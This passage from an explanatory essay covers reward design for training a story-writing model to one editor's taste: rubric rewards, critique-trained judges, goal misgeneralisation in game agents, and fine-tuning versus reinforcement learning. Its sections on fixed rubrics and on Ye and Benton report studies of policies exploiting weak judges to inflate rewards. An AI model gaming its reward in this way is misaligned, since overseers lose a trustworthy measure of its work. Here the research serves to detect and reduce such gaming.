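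In one set of experiments, a small model learned from a dataset's own labels and then labelled new pairs to train a larger model. When both learned from the UltraFeedback dataset, the larger Llama model beat the small one by 1.7 points on new UltraFeedback pairs, 5.8 points on a second dataset and 0.6 points on a third. The gain on UltraFeedback therefore did not predict the gain on either of the other datasets.

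Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls the model's hidden representations toward features peculiar to that dataset. They therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original representations:

loss = preference loss + λ · (average squared change in the hidden representation)

The penalty resembles the KL penalty on a policy, but it restricts how the model represents an answer instead of which answers it writes. In the Llama example, it increased the three gains to 2.3, 6.0 and 4.4 points. Stopping training early or limiting the number of trainable parameters also helped in a related test, though less. The penalty has to be weak, because the model learned less from the preferences at the stronger settings tested. It also doesn't always work. One Qwen model did slightly better than its teacher on familiar data but 2.6 points worse on another dataset.

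The teacher's mistakes caused little of the loss from changing datasets. On unfamiliar datasets, ordinary training fell 6.4 points short of what the larger model could reach with original labels. The small teacher's errors accounted for 1.2 of those points, so about 5.2 would have remained even with the dataset's own labels. The penalty reduced the total to 5.5 points, almost entirely by removing the part caused by the teacher. Le and colleagues changed prompts, styles and raters at once, so we can't tell from their experiments how much of the remaining loss comes from real disagreement between groups of people. No training method could remove the part due to disagreement unless the judge also had information about whose taste to follow.

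### One person's taste

The scientific judge learned from people who cite papers, and the story judges learned from Reddit readers and a group of screenwriters. But a single editor might be willing to make a few hundred comparisons at most.

In principle, a few comparisons could be enough to identify a rater's taste. Each two-way comparison can at best rule out half of the candidate tastes, so ten can single out one among a thousand. If a tenth of the rater's answers are slips, each answer carries only about half as much information, and at least 19 comparisons are needed. These numbers assume that the rater's taste is among the thousand candidates and that each pair of stories splits the remaining candidates evenly. Two random stories usually don't split them evenly, because the better-written one wins under most candidate tastes.

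A score conditioned on the rater takes its candidates from other people's comparisons, so it can miss whatever those people didn't care about. Candidates can also come from a pretrained model's hidden representation. If that representation already distinguishes earned endings from unearned ones, the editor's comparisons only need to determine how much weight to give that difference. If it doesn't, a few hundred comparisons are unlikely to teach the model the distinction. A penalty like the one Le and colleagues used could keep her small set of pairs from distorting what the model had already learned.

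She can get more information from each comparison by choosing pairs on which plausible judges disagree. If a general story judge agrees with her 70% of the time, only about 30 of 100 random pairs show where she differs from other readers. Pairs where the general judge prefers the kind of story she tends to dislike would be much more informative.

She should also answer some of the pairs twice, a few weeks apart. Suppose she gives the same answer 82% of the time. If her slips are independent, about one answer in ten goes against her settled preference, so even a perfect judge would agree with only about 90% of her answers. She will also need more than 100 held-out pairs to test a judge reliably. On 100 pairs, a judge whose true rate of agreement with her is 70% will typically score between 61% and 79%, so she could easily mistake a judge that has learned only what most readers like for one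 that has learned her taste.

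## Written criteria drawn from rated examples

A comparison records which story the editor prefers, and the judge has to infer why. The editor can also write down her reasons, or have a language model suggest them from her ratings. A rubric lists these reasons as criteria that a judge can check one by one, and the policy earns reward for new stories that meet them. It earns no extra reward for resembling a story she loved, unless a criterion describes something that only that story has.

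Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the weighted share of the criteria that an output meets:

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here x is the prompt and y is the output. cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the output meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. In the experiments, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10 worked better overall than using these fixed weights.

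### One opening under three rubrics

Suppose one of the editor's loved stories begins: "Every morning I poured two cups of coffee, and when his went cold I drank that one too." For a new prompt about a family, the policy writes three openings:

- Coffee: "Each day I filled two mugs with coffee, and once his was cold I drank it as well."
- Cake: "Dad cut the cake into five, looked around the table and pushed two slices back together."
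- Snow: "Grief had settled over the house like snow, soft and silent and complete."

The coffee opening is a near-duplicate. The cake opening has a new scene but uses the same device, an everyday action that reveals an absence the narrator never mentions. The snow opening states the feeling directly, in a polished phrase that many readers would accept as good writing.

Someone could explain the editor's rating with any of these rubrics (weights in brackets):

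- Details: the narrator makes two cups of coffee (3) and drinks the second one cold (2).
- Device: an everyday action shows that someone is missing (3), and the narrator doesn't name the loss or the grief (2).
- Loose: the opening is well written (1).

| Opening | Details | Device | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cake | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Snow | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The details rubric is effectively a similarity reward, and partial credit for the first cup could lead the policy to reproduce the whole sentence. The loose rubric gives all three openings the same reward, so the policy learns nothing. If the judge gave marks out of ten instead, the loose rubric would become a general quality score, and the snow opening might well get the highest mark.

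Only the device rubric separates the cake from the snow. It gives the coffee opening, a near-copy, the same reward as the cake, but the policy is unlikely to write that opening by chance. An editor who wants to rule out copies completely needs a separate check against her rated stories, such as n-gram overlap.

The device rubric can still cause a kind of copying. If the editor applies it to every prompt, every story will open with somebody missing, including the comedies. She could widen the criterion to "an early detail lets the reader work something out", which also suits a comedy, but the judge then has to decide much more for itself. She may also have loved the sentence for a reason the rubric misses, such as its rhythm. She can test this on stories she has already rated. If the ones she rated "okay" meet a criterion as often as the ones she loved, that criterion probably isn't why she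 loved them.

### Criteria for one prompt, one task or every task

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for making assistants harmless, has a language model use a written principle to choose between two answers, trains a preference model on those choices, and uses that model as the reward. Anthropic also studied how specific the principles should be. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared a preference model based on four principles against each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power, with one based on the general instruction to do what is best for humanity.

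The general version discouraged the five traits almost as well. Used as a reward, it produced an assistant almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with principles about specific harms. Only large models generalised this way, and detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model fills in a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data, and so may favour views that are common there. That is tolerable for harms that most people recognise, but an editor with unusual taste who relied on a similarly general phrase would get a model that applied common taste instead.

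Specific criteria did better in medicine. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, using a reference answer, with seven or eight criteria on average. A fixed list of four criteria for every question (correct, complete, concise and helpful) worked less well as a reward. In a smaller experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark graded with rubrics by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others:

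| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark out of ten, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Written criteria added eight points even without a reference answer, and the reference answer added another four. But HealthBench favours this method because it also scores answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. On multiple-choice science questions, where style can't help, the best rubric reward beat the plain mark by a relative 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

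A rubric drawn from a reference answer can easily include details from that answer. One of the medical rubrics requires a recommendation of about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, the dose in the reference answer. The reward should check this detail for a doctor's question. But the same procedure applied to the story the editor loved would produce the rubric about coffee cups.

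Criteria written for a single prompt may have no advantage when there is no right answer for them to include. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write video scripts and told the rubric writer not to prescribe a particular plot. Policies trained with one fixed rubric for each type of video scored 72.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 72.0 for policies trained with a fixed rubric for each prompt.

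*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines general principles with criteria specific to each pair of answers. Some principles apply to all tasks, and others only to domains such as creative writing. The judge lists how the two answers differ, then uses the principles to write criteria about those differences. It gives each criterion a weight wₖ and a verdict vₖ from −2 (clearly worse) to 2 (clearly better), and the score is Σₖ wₖvₖ / Σₖ wₖ. For the cake and snow openings, the judge would write criteria about showing and naming grief, but none about grammar, because both openings are grammatical.

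Jia and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The figures are the percentage of test cases in which the judge was right:

| Version | RewardBench v2 | Chinese user preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Without listing the differences first | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Original principles, before refinement | 85.4 | 74.6 |

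Refining the principles mattered most. One model proposed changes to the general principles and was told only how well each changed version predicted about 2,000 human choices. It never saw the answers people had chosen between, so it couldn't write rules about the details of a particular answer. For the domain principles, people studied the judge's mistakes and had to correct them with abstract, reusable principles, which they then tested on held-out cases. The editor could likewise let a model propose criteria without showing it her stories, then keep the ones that predict her ratings.

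A policy trained with the system as its reward averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 when trained with a conventional reward model. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, and the score on another fell by a point, so the improvement is narrower than the average suggests.

### Learning from an expert's critiques

An editor who writes a page about what works in a story gives far more information than a rating of "love" or "okay" would. But she can't do this for every rollout in a training run. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested using a limited number of such critiques to improve a weaker judge, which then scored the rollouts.

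In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words from 500 prompts, each a topic of a few words. Another copy of Qwen3-8B was the weak judge. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model standing in for a human. It critiqued each story, then marked it out of 100. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for experiments in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

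Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's marks, which took on the order of 100,000 marked outputs. The average mark rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They stopped there because further training made the outputs lose their variety. They then measured other methods by how much of this rise they recovered, so a method that raised the stories' marks by 19.5 points would have recovered 50%.

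The method based on rubrics repeats four steps. For stories, they are:

1. The policy writes stories, and the expert critiques and marks them.
2. The expert model reads ten of the stories, with its own critiques and the weak judge's gradings, and writes a rubric. The program collects 20 rubrics made this way and keeps the three that bring the weak judge closest to the expert on 800 stories.
3. The policy trains for 50 steps, with the weak judge using those rubrics and grading each story several times.
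4. The expert marks 100 new stories. If the average hasn't clearly fallen, step 3 repeats. If it has, the policy has begun to exploit the judge, and the process returns to step 1 for new rubrics.

To choose the rubrics in step 2, the program measures how well the weak judge's advantages correlate with the expert's among stories for the same prompt. A small training step makes each story more or less probable in proportion to the weak judge's advantage, so the expert's average mark changes by roughly

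Δ(expert's average mark) ∝ E[R · A]

where R is the expert's mark and A is the weak judge's advantage. This is positive when the two correlate. It is only an approximation for small steps, and the correlation falls as training goes on. In later rounds the expert's marks sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive.

The table shows how much of the gap each reward recovered, and how many expert samples it needed compared with direct training.

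| Source of the reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Weak judge with rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Weak judge fine-tuned on critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The rubrics clearly improved on the plain instructions for stories, but did no better than them for research plans. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable judge needs less explicit guidance. The story rubrics took about 3,000 expert samples, most of which were used to choose between rubrics and check for exploitation, and very few to write the rubrics.

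Nearly all the improvement from renewing the rubrics came early, and later rubrics soon gave almost every story a high mark. Separate rubrics for each prompt barely helped, but showing the judge two critiqued stories for the same prompt recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 samples. Choosing the stories on which the judge and the expert disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random. Quality varied more between two rubrics written from the same ten stories than between these two ways of choosing stories, so an editor should write several versions of a rubric and test them all.

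Fine-tuning was much more effective. The weak judge learned to write the expert's critique and mark, initially from 3,000 to 20,000 critiqued stories, with more added from the current policy every few hundred steps. When a judge was trained to predict only the marks, with as much data as the largest of these runs, the policy learned to exploit it within 200 steps after every update. But a judge trained on only the critiques did as well as one trained on both. This is good evidence for asking raters to explain their marks, because a mark of 80 is compatible with many rewards and a critique that praises the ending rules most of them out.

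Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They used Claude in place of a human expert, which they acknowledge is a simplification, and measured success by Claude's own marks. Recovering 100% of the gap therefore means scoring as high with Claude as a model trained directly on Claude's marks. Even 3,000 samples would be a lot for one editor to read.

### How fixed rubrics fail

A criterion stops affecting the policy update once every rollout in the group meets it, because it then adds the same amount to every reward. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and all eight stories for a prompt meet four of them. If half the stories also meet the fifth, their rewards are 1.0 and the others' are 0.8. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. The fifth criterion alone determines these advantages, even if it was the least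 important to the editor, and they are as large as if half the stories had met all five criteria and half had met none.

A policy can also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion, or the judge's loose reading of it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model that Gunjal and colleagues had used. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured what share a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The policy's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%.

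Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted something related but different. An editor can avoid much of the first problem by splitting criteria that have several parts. The device rubric already does this, with one criterion for the action and another for leaving the loss unnamed.

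Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes fewer resources to measure. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores stopped rising. The gap can't be used to detect a flaw in the rubric itself, because the answers were sampled with that rubric in the prompt.

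The rubric's omissions were a problem even with the stronger judge. When strong models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained one. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, and so encouraged longer answers with more claims. Similarly, a story rubric that rewards a vivid image, a surprise and a telling gesture could lead the policy to fit all three into every paragraph, because no criterion would penalise the excess.

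Several projects try to limit this exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge known biases to see when a policy begins to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so the rubric keeps changing. But over many steps the policy still trains on the same criteria, so dropping some at random can't add a quality that none of them covers.

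### Replacing criteria during training

*RARE* deals with saturation by changing the rubric as the policy improves. The policy writes eight scripts for a prompt, and a judge scores them on three to eight criteria. If all eight scripts get full marks on a criterion, that criterion can be replaced. GPT-5.4 looks for differences in quality that the remaining criteria miss, and writes up to three new criteria about them. The judge scores the same eight scripts again before the program updates the policy.

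In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained everything the prompt had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the final revelation explained the earlier clues. One script met this criterion and got full marks, while another got none because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

Tian and colleagues tested three ways of writing the new criteria: as good qualities, as flaws to avoid, or as a mixture of both. GPT-5.4 then scored the final policies on twelve fixed measures. The table shows these scores converted to a scale of 100.

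| Rubric used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 63.7 |
| Fixed, one per prompt | 72.0 |
| Fixed, shared by a type of video | 72.8 |
| Shared, with periodic revisions | 73.9 |
| One per prompt, new criteria about good qualities | 74.0 |
| One per prompt, mixed new criteria | 74.6 |
| One per prompt, new criteria about flaws | 75.8 |

Criteria that describe flaws probably transfer better than criteria that describe good qualities, because a writer can fix a flaw in many ways. For example, "The revelation leaves clues unexplained" applies to any ghost story. A criterion that describes a good quality can more easily turn into instructions for a particular kind of story.

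About 78% of the updates with criteria about flaws produced differences in score where there had been none. The policies also largely kept meeting the replaced criteria, although the reward no longer required it. The same model wrote the new criteria and gave the final scores, so the human comparison is important. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts, and three of them rated each pair. The majority preferred the policy trained with changing criteria in 38 pairs and the one trained with fixed criteria in 13. On a general writing benchmark, the gain was much smaller, from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10.

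Tian and colleagues also adapted two earlier methods for revising rubrics, and both did worse than the fixed rubrics. In those experiments and in *RARE*, a model selects what the policy should improve next, so over a long run a rubric that began with the editor's taste could come to reflect GPT-5.4's. She could prevent this by reading a group of stories that all got full marks and saying what still separates the best from the rest. Nobody has tested combining her critiques with selective replacement, and it might not work, since the later rubrics in Ye and Benton's experiment were disappointing.

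### What the editor can't write down

Kant thought that no set of rules could replace examples in teaching taste. Many skilled people would agree, because they can recognise good work without being able to say what makes it good. Philosophers call this knowledge tacit. If part of the editor's taste is tacit, a rubric leaves it out, and training may weaken it while improving the qualities she wrote down. Accuracy and concision suffered in this way in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, though both are easy to write down. The reasons she does give may also be wrong, as Hume would have expected.

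The best reply is that a rubric only has to help rank a handful of stories for the same prompt, not define good writing. People can often say what is wrong with a particular ending even if they have no theory of endings. The reward can also include something else, such as an overall judgement of the story, to capture what the criteria miss.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, built a reward of this kind. GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt before training, and a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or unmet. The judge separately gives the whole answer a mark out of ten, without using the rubric. For requirements such as a word limit, a program does the checking. With all three scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

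R = (rubric + code + α · overall) / (2 + α)

where α sets the weight of the overall mark and falls during training. The table shows how well versions of this reward ranked existing answers, and how well a model with 7 billion parameters wrote after training on them. The untrained model's writing score was 50.4.

| Reward | Ranking answers | Writing after training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mark only | 80.0 | 53.2 |
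| Rubric only | 77.0 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 84.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall mark and code | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Conventional reward model | 84.1 | 58.7 |

The ranking results support the reply because the overall mark captured something the criteria missed, but the training results support it much less. Adding the overall mark to the rubric improved the writing by only half a point, about as much as the score varied between runs. The written criteria produced most of the gain, and they roughly matched a reward model trained on human preferences. But one general model wrote the rubrics from the prompts alone and another gave the overall marks, so the results are weak evidence about one person's tacit taste. The editor would need to replace the overall mark with a judge trained on her own comparisons.

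Ye and Benton's results are encouraging too, since critiques without marks were enough to train a good judge. But Claude wrote its reasons before giving its mark, so the mark could follow from them. An editor may feel that a story is wonderful before she looks for reasons, and her critiques might then leave out what moved her.

She can measure how much her written criteria leave out. Suppose that on pairs she set aside, a judge using only her rubric agrees with her 75% of the time, and adding a judge trained on her comparisons raises this to 82%. The seven-point gain comes from preferences that are evident in her choices but missing from her rubric. If she is consistent enough for a perfect judge to reach 90%, there are another eight points that neither the rubric nor the trained judge captures yet.

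## How the range of training tasks limits what transfers

A policy can end up narrow even if the reward ranks stories on any subject exactly as the editor would, because training only scores answers to the training prompts.

Take a painting model that earns 0.8 for a good picture of the requested subject and 0.1 for a good picture of something else. It could learn any of three strategies:

- paint this flower: the same hibiscus, whatever the prompt;
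- look it up: one fixed picture for each training subject, and the hibiscus for anything else;
- paint any subject in this manner: whatever the prompt requests, in the same soft washes.

| Strategy | Average reward, 1 training subject | 2 subjects | 20 subjects | Reward on a new subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint this flower | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Look it up | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
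| Paint any subject in this manner | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With one subject, all three strategies get the same reward, so more training on that prompt can't distinguish between them. Which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias and earlier training. A second subject rules out always producing the same flower. The look-up strategy still gets as much reward as the general one however many subjects there are, but it becomes harder to learn as subjects are added. A model can memorise twenty pictures, but if it sees thousands of subjects once each, it needs a method that works across them.

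Even rare subjects can have a large effect on training, because GRPO compares rollouts within one prompt. If 2% of prompts ask for something other than a hibiscus, always painting the flower lowers average reward by only 0.014. But in a group of rollouts for a horse prompt, a horse earns 0.7 more than a flower. The policy can learn from that difference only if the group contains a horse. If it paints the flower in 95% of its attempts at a horse, about a third of groups of eight still contain at least one horse. At 99.9%, fewer than one group in a hundred does, so adding new subjects late in training may have no effect.

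### Thousands of levels of one game

Video games gave researchers an early way to measure how the range of training tasks affects transfer, because a program can generate as many levels as they want. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and another agent on a new level in every episode, about two million in total. All agents trained for the same number of time steps. The table shows success rates for a small network and a deeper one.

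| Training levels | Small network: training levels | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| New level every time | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

An agent trained on 100 game levels mastered them almost perfectly but failed a third of new ones. As the number of training levels grew, a small network did worse on those levels and better on new ones, as one would expect if it could no longer memorise them. The number of levels needed depends on the network and the game. In a maze game, agents had to train on about 64,000 mazes to solve 98% of new ones.

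### When every level shares a coincidence

All of those levels, even the two million, had the coin at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to a random place to test which of the two an agent had learned. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

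*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels that got the moved coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could come just from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A third was rewarded only for opening chests and trained in levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, though half were useless.

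In CoinRun, agents went for the coin far more often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents found coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only its rightmost fifth. The maze agents, however, kept relying on the corner until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area.

These failures differ from reward hacking, because the agents earn little reward on the new levels and the reward is right.

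### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The game agents all learned by reinforcement learning, so the method doesn't guarantee transfer. But *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), an influential experiment on language models, found that it transfers much better than supervised fine-tuning. Chu, Zhai and colleagues briefly fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, then continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. They used a navigation task and a card game in which the model has to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in testing, and the navigation task switched from compass directions to "left" and "right".

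| Test | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The collapse after fine-tuning is more striking than the gains from reinforcement learning. Part of those gains depended on letting the model revise its answer after a program had checked it. In the text version of the card game, the gain on new values was 5.99 points with ten checks and 0.48 with one. Reinforcement learning failed altogether without the initial fine-tuning, and it couldn't repair a model that had already been fine-tuned for too long.

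Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and found that the fine-tuned model had learned to ignore the instructions because they never varied in training. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, they renamed the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" in the test prompts, but the model kept using the old names. To check that it could still solve the puzzles, they gave it prompts with the new names but accepted only the old ones, and it succeeded 93% of the time.

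They then replaced the command names with random words in every training example. In another version, the examples also showed written reasoning. The table gives success rates for a Qwen model, with results for the three sets of new commands averaged.

| Training | Original commands | New commands | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Varied commands, answers only | 91% | 88% | 9% |
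| Fixed commands, with reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% |
| Varied commands, with reasoning | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 67% | 10% |

Training on varied commands fixed the response to new commands but did not help with harder puzzles. Variety helps with the feature that varies. Similarly, moving the coin during training worked where two million levels with a fixed coin had not.

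The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. A model trained by reinforcement learning wrote the reasoning examples, so the fine-tuned models may have got some of their ability to generalise from that model. The baseline was also weak, since the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning solved only 43% even of the original puzzles.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to another unfairness in such comparisons. Reinforcement learning usually samples several answers per prompt (eight in their study), while fine-tuning often gets one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one correct answer per prompt did worse. Fine-tuning did nearly as well as reinforcement learning when given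 the same number of correct answers (about 39,000), and equally well when they also added incorrect answers to match the total number (about 138,000).

Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods used to solve the problems and found 138, most of them rare. The larger sets, which had more answers per prompt, covered more of the rare methods, and models fine-tuned on them used those methods more often on the new tasks. Fine-tuning on the best mixture of data beat reinforcement learning, although 90% of that mixture came from the model trained with reinforcement learning.

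Part of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage is also that it does less damage to abilities the model already has. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps old abilities, not whether it gains new ones. The text navigation test is a good example, since the starting model already scored 80.8%. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning largely preserves the base model's internal representations, while fine-tuning quickly adds specialised features.

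*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that early fine-tuning checkpoints make better starting points for reinforcement learning, and that the best fine-tuned model isn't necessarily the best one to train further. An editor who fine-tunes a model on stories she loves before reinforcement learning should therefore stop fine-tuning early.

### Training on a single example

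Training on one mathematics problem can be enough to improve a model's performance on many others, which is puzzling if range matters so much. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single question about wind pressure on a sail, copied 128 times to fill each batch. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 varied problems, rose from 36.0% to about 74%, roughly the same as with 1,209 training problems. The model soon answered the training question correctly almost every time, yet its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand steps. Eventually its reasoning on the training question turned into multilingual gibberish, but its answers to other questions remained readable and accurate.

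The model probably learned very little mathematics from the sail question. Before training, it already answered 12.7 in most attempts, which is more accurate than the official answer of 12.8. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to correcting the format of its answers. When they trained it with no reward, only a term that encourages varied outputs, its score rose to 63.4%, about 70% of the gain from their full method. It reached 64.4% even when the target answer was 929725, an absurd value that it almost never produced. A general Llama model gained only five points from the sail question, from 40.8% to 45.8%.

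A single example can bring out a skill that the base model already has. Agents trained on CoinRun started with no skills, which is probably why they needed thousands of levels. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem designed to combine several disciplines worked better than any natural one. The content of a prompt can therefore matter more than the number of prompts.

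Training on one lighthouse prompt might bring out a general habit, such as planning the ending before writing, but it can't teach the policy which of its many possible styles the editor wants on other subjects. The watercolour model trained on one hibiscus did not generalise to other drawing tasks.

### From checkable answers to taste

Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the answer, and Lin and colleagues say that creative writing needs separate study. The basic argument still applies to creative writing. If two strategies get the same reward on every training prompt, the reward can't distinguish between them, whether a program or an editor assigns it. But we can't apply the numbers from these tasks to writing, for example by inferring from CoinRun that a model needs 4,000 prompts to learn to write stories.

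Widening the range of prompts is also riskier when training taste than when training arithmetic. A program that checks arithmetic is just as reliable on new problems, but a reward fitted to stories on a few subjects may misjudge stories on others, and a policy trained on a wider range of prompts would then learn from those wrong scores. The editor should widen her prompts only as far as the reward still matches her own ratings, which she can check by rating a few of the policy's stories on each new subject.

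Whether a writing style succeeds depends on the task, unlike whether a sum is correct. A slow, melancholy style that suits a ghost story can ruin a comedy.

### Number, variety of examples and variety of prompts

A developer who hears that a model "needs more data" could add three different things, each of which solves a different problem.

| Quantity | What remains unclear if there is too little |
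|---|---|
| Number of rated examples | Whether a rating reflects a real preference or a slip |
| Variety of rated examples | Which of the features that loved examples share made them good |
| Variety of prompts | Whether the policy has learned a method or a fixed answer |

In supervised fine-tuning, a wider range of examples also means a wider range of prompts, because each example supplies both a prompt and an answer. In reinforcement learning, the rated examples and the prompts are separate. The watercolour project had 178 rated paintings, all of hibiscuses, and a single prompt. Another thousand rated hibiscuses would add examples without widening either range. Adding rated paintings of horses would help the reward judge horses, but the policy would never have to paint one unless the project also added prompts for horses. If it added only the prompts, the reward would have to judge the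 horses from what it had learned about flowers.

Rewording the hibiscus prompt five hundred times would add prompts but no new subjects. It would help the policy handle new wordings, as varied commands did in Sokoban, but it wouldn't help with a new subject such as horses.

### Losing variety during training

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a policy that began with varied outputs. Suppose the base model answers the lighthouse prompt with ghost stories and comedies equally often, and the reward is 0.01 higher for ghost stories. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the optimal policy writes ghost stories 55% of the time. This rises to 88% at β = 0.005 and 100% without the penalty. The narrowing is hard to reverse, because once comedies have fallen to 1% of rollouts, 92% of groups of eight contain none.

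A common measure of variety is entropy:

H = −Σ p · ln p

where p is the probability of each kind of output and exp(H) is the effective number of kinds. A policy that writes five kinds of story equally often scores 5. If it writes one kind 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, it scores 3.4, though all five still occur.

Training programs usually measure entropy over the next token, which is easy to calculate but can mislead. A policy can vary its adjectives while repeating the same plot, in which a keeper finds a letter. Entropy also rose in the single-example experiment as the answers to the training question degenerated into gibberish. Grouping whole stories by kind, as NoveltyBench does, is more reliable. Grouping the base model's stories the same way would show which kinds training has removed.

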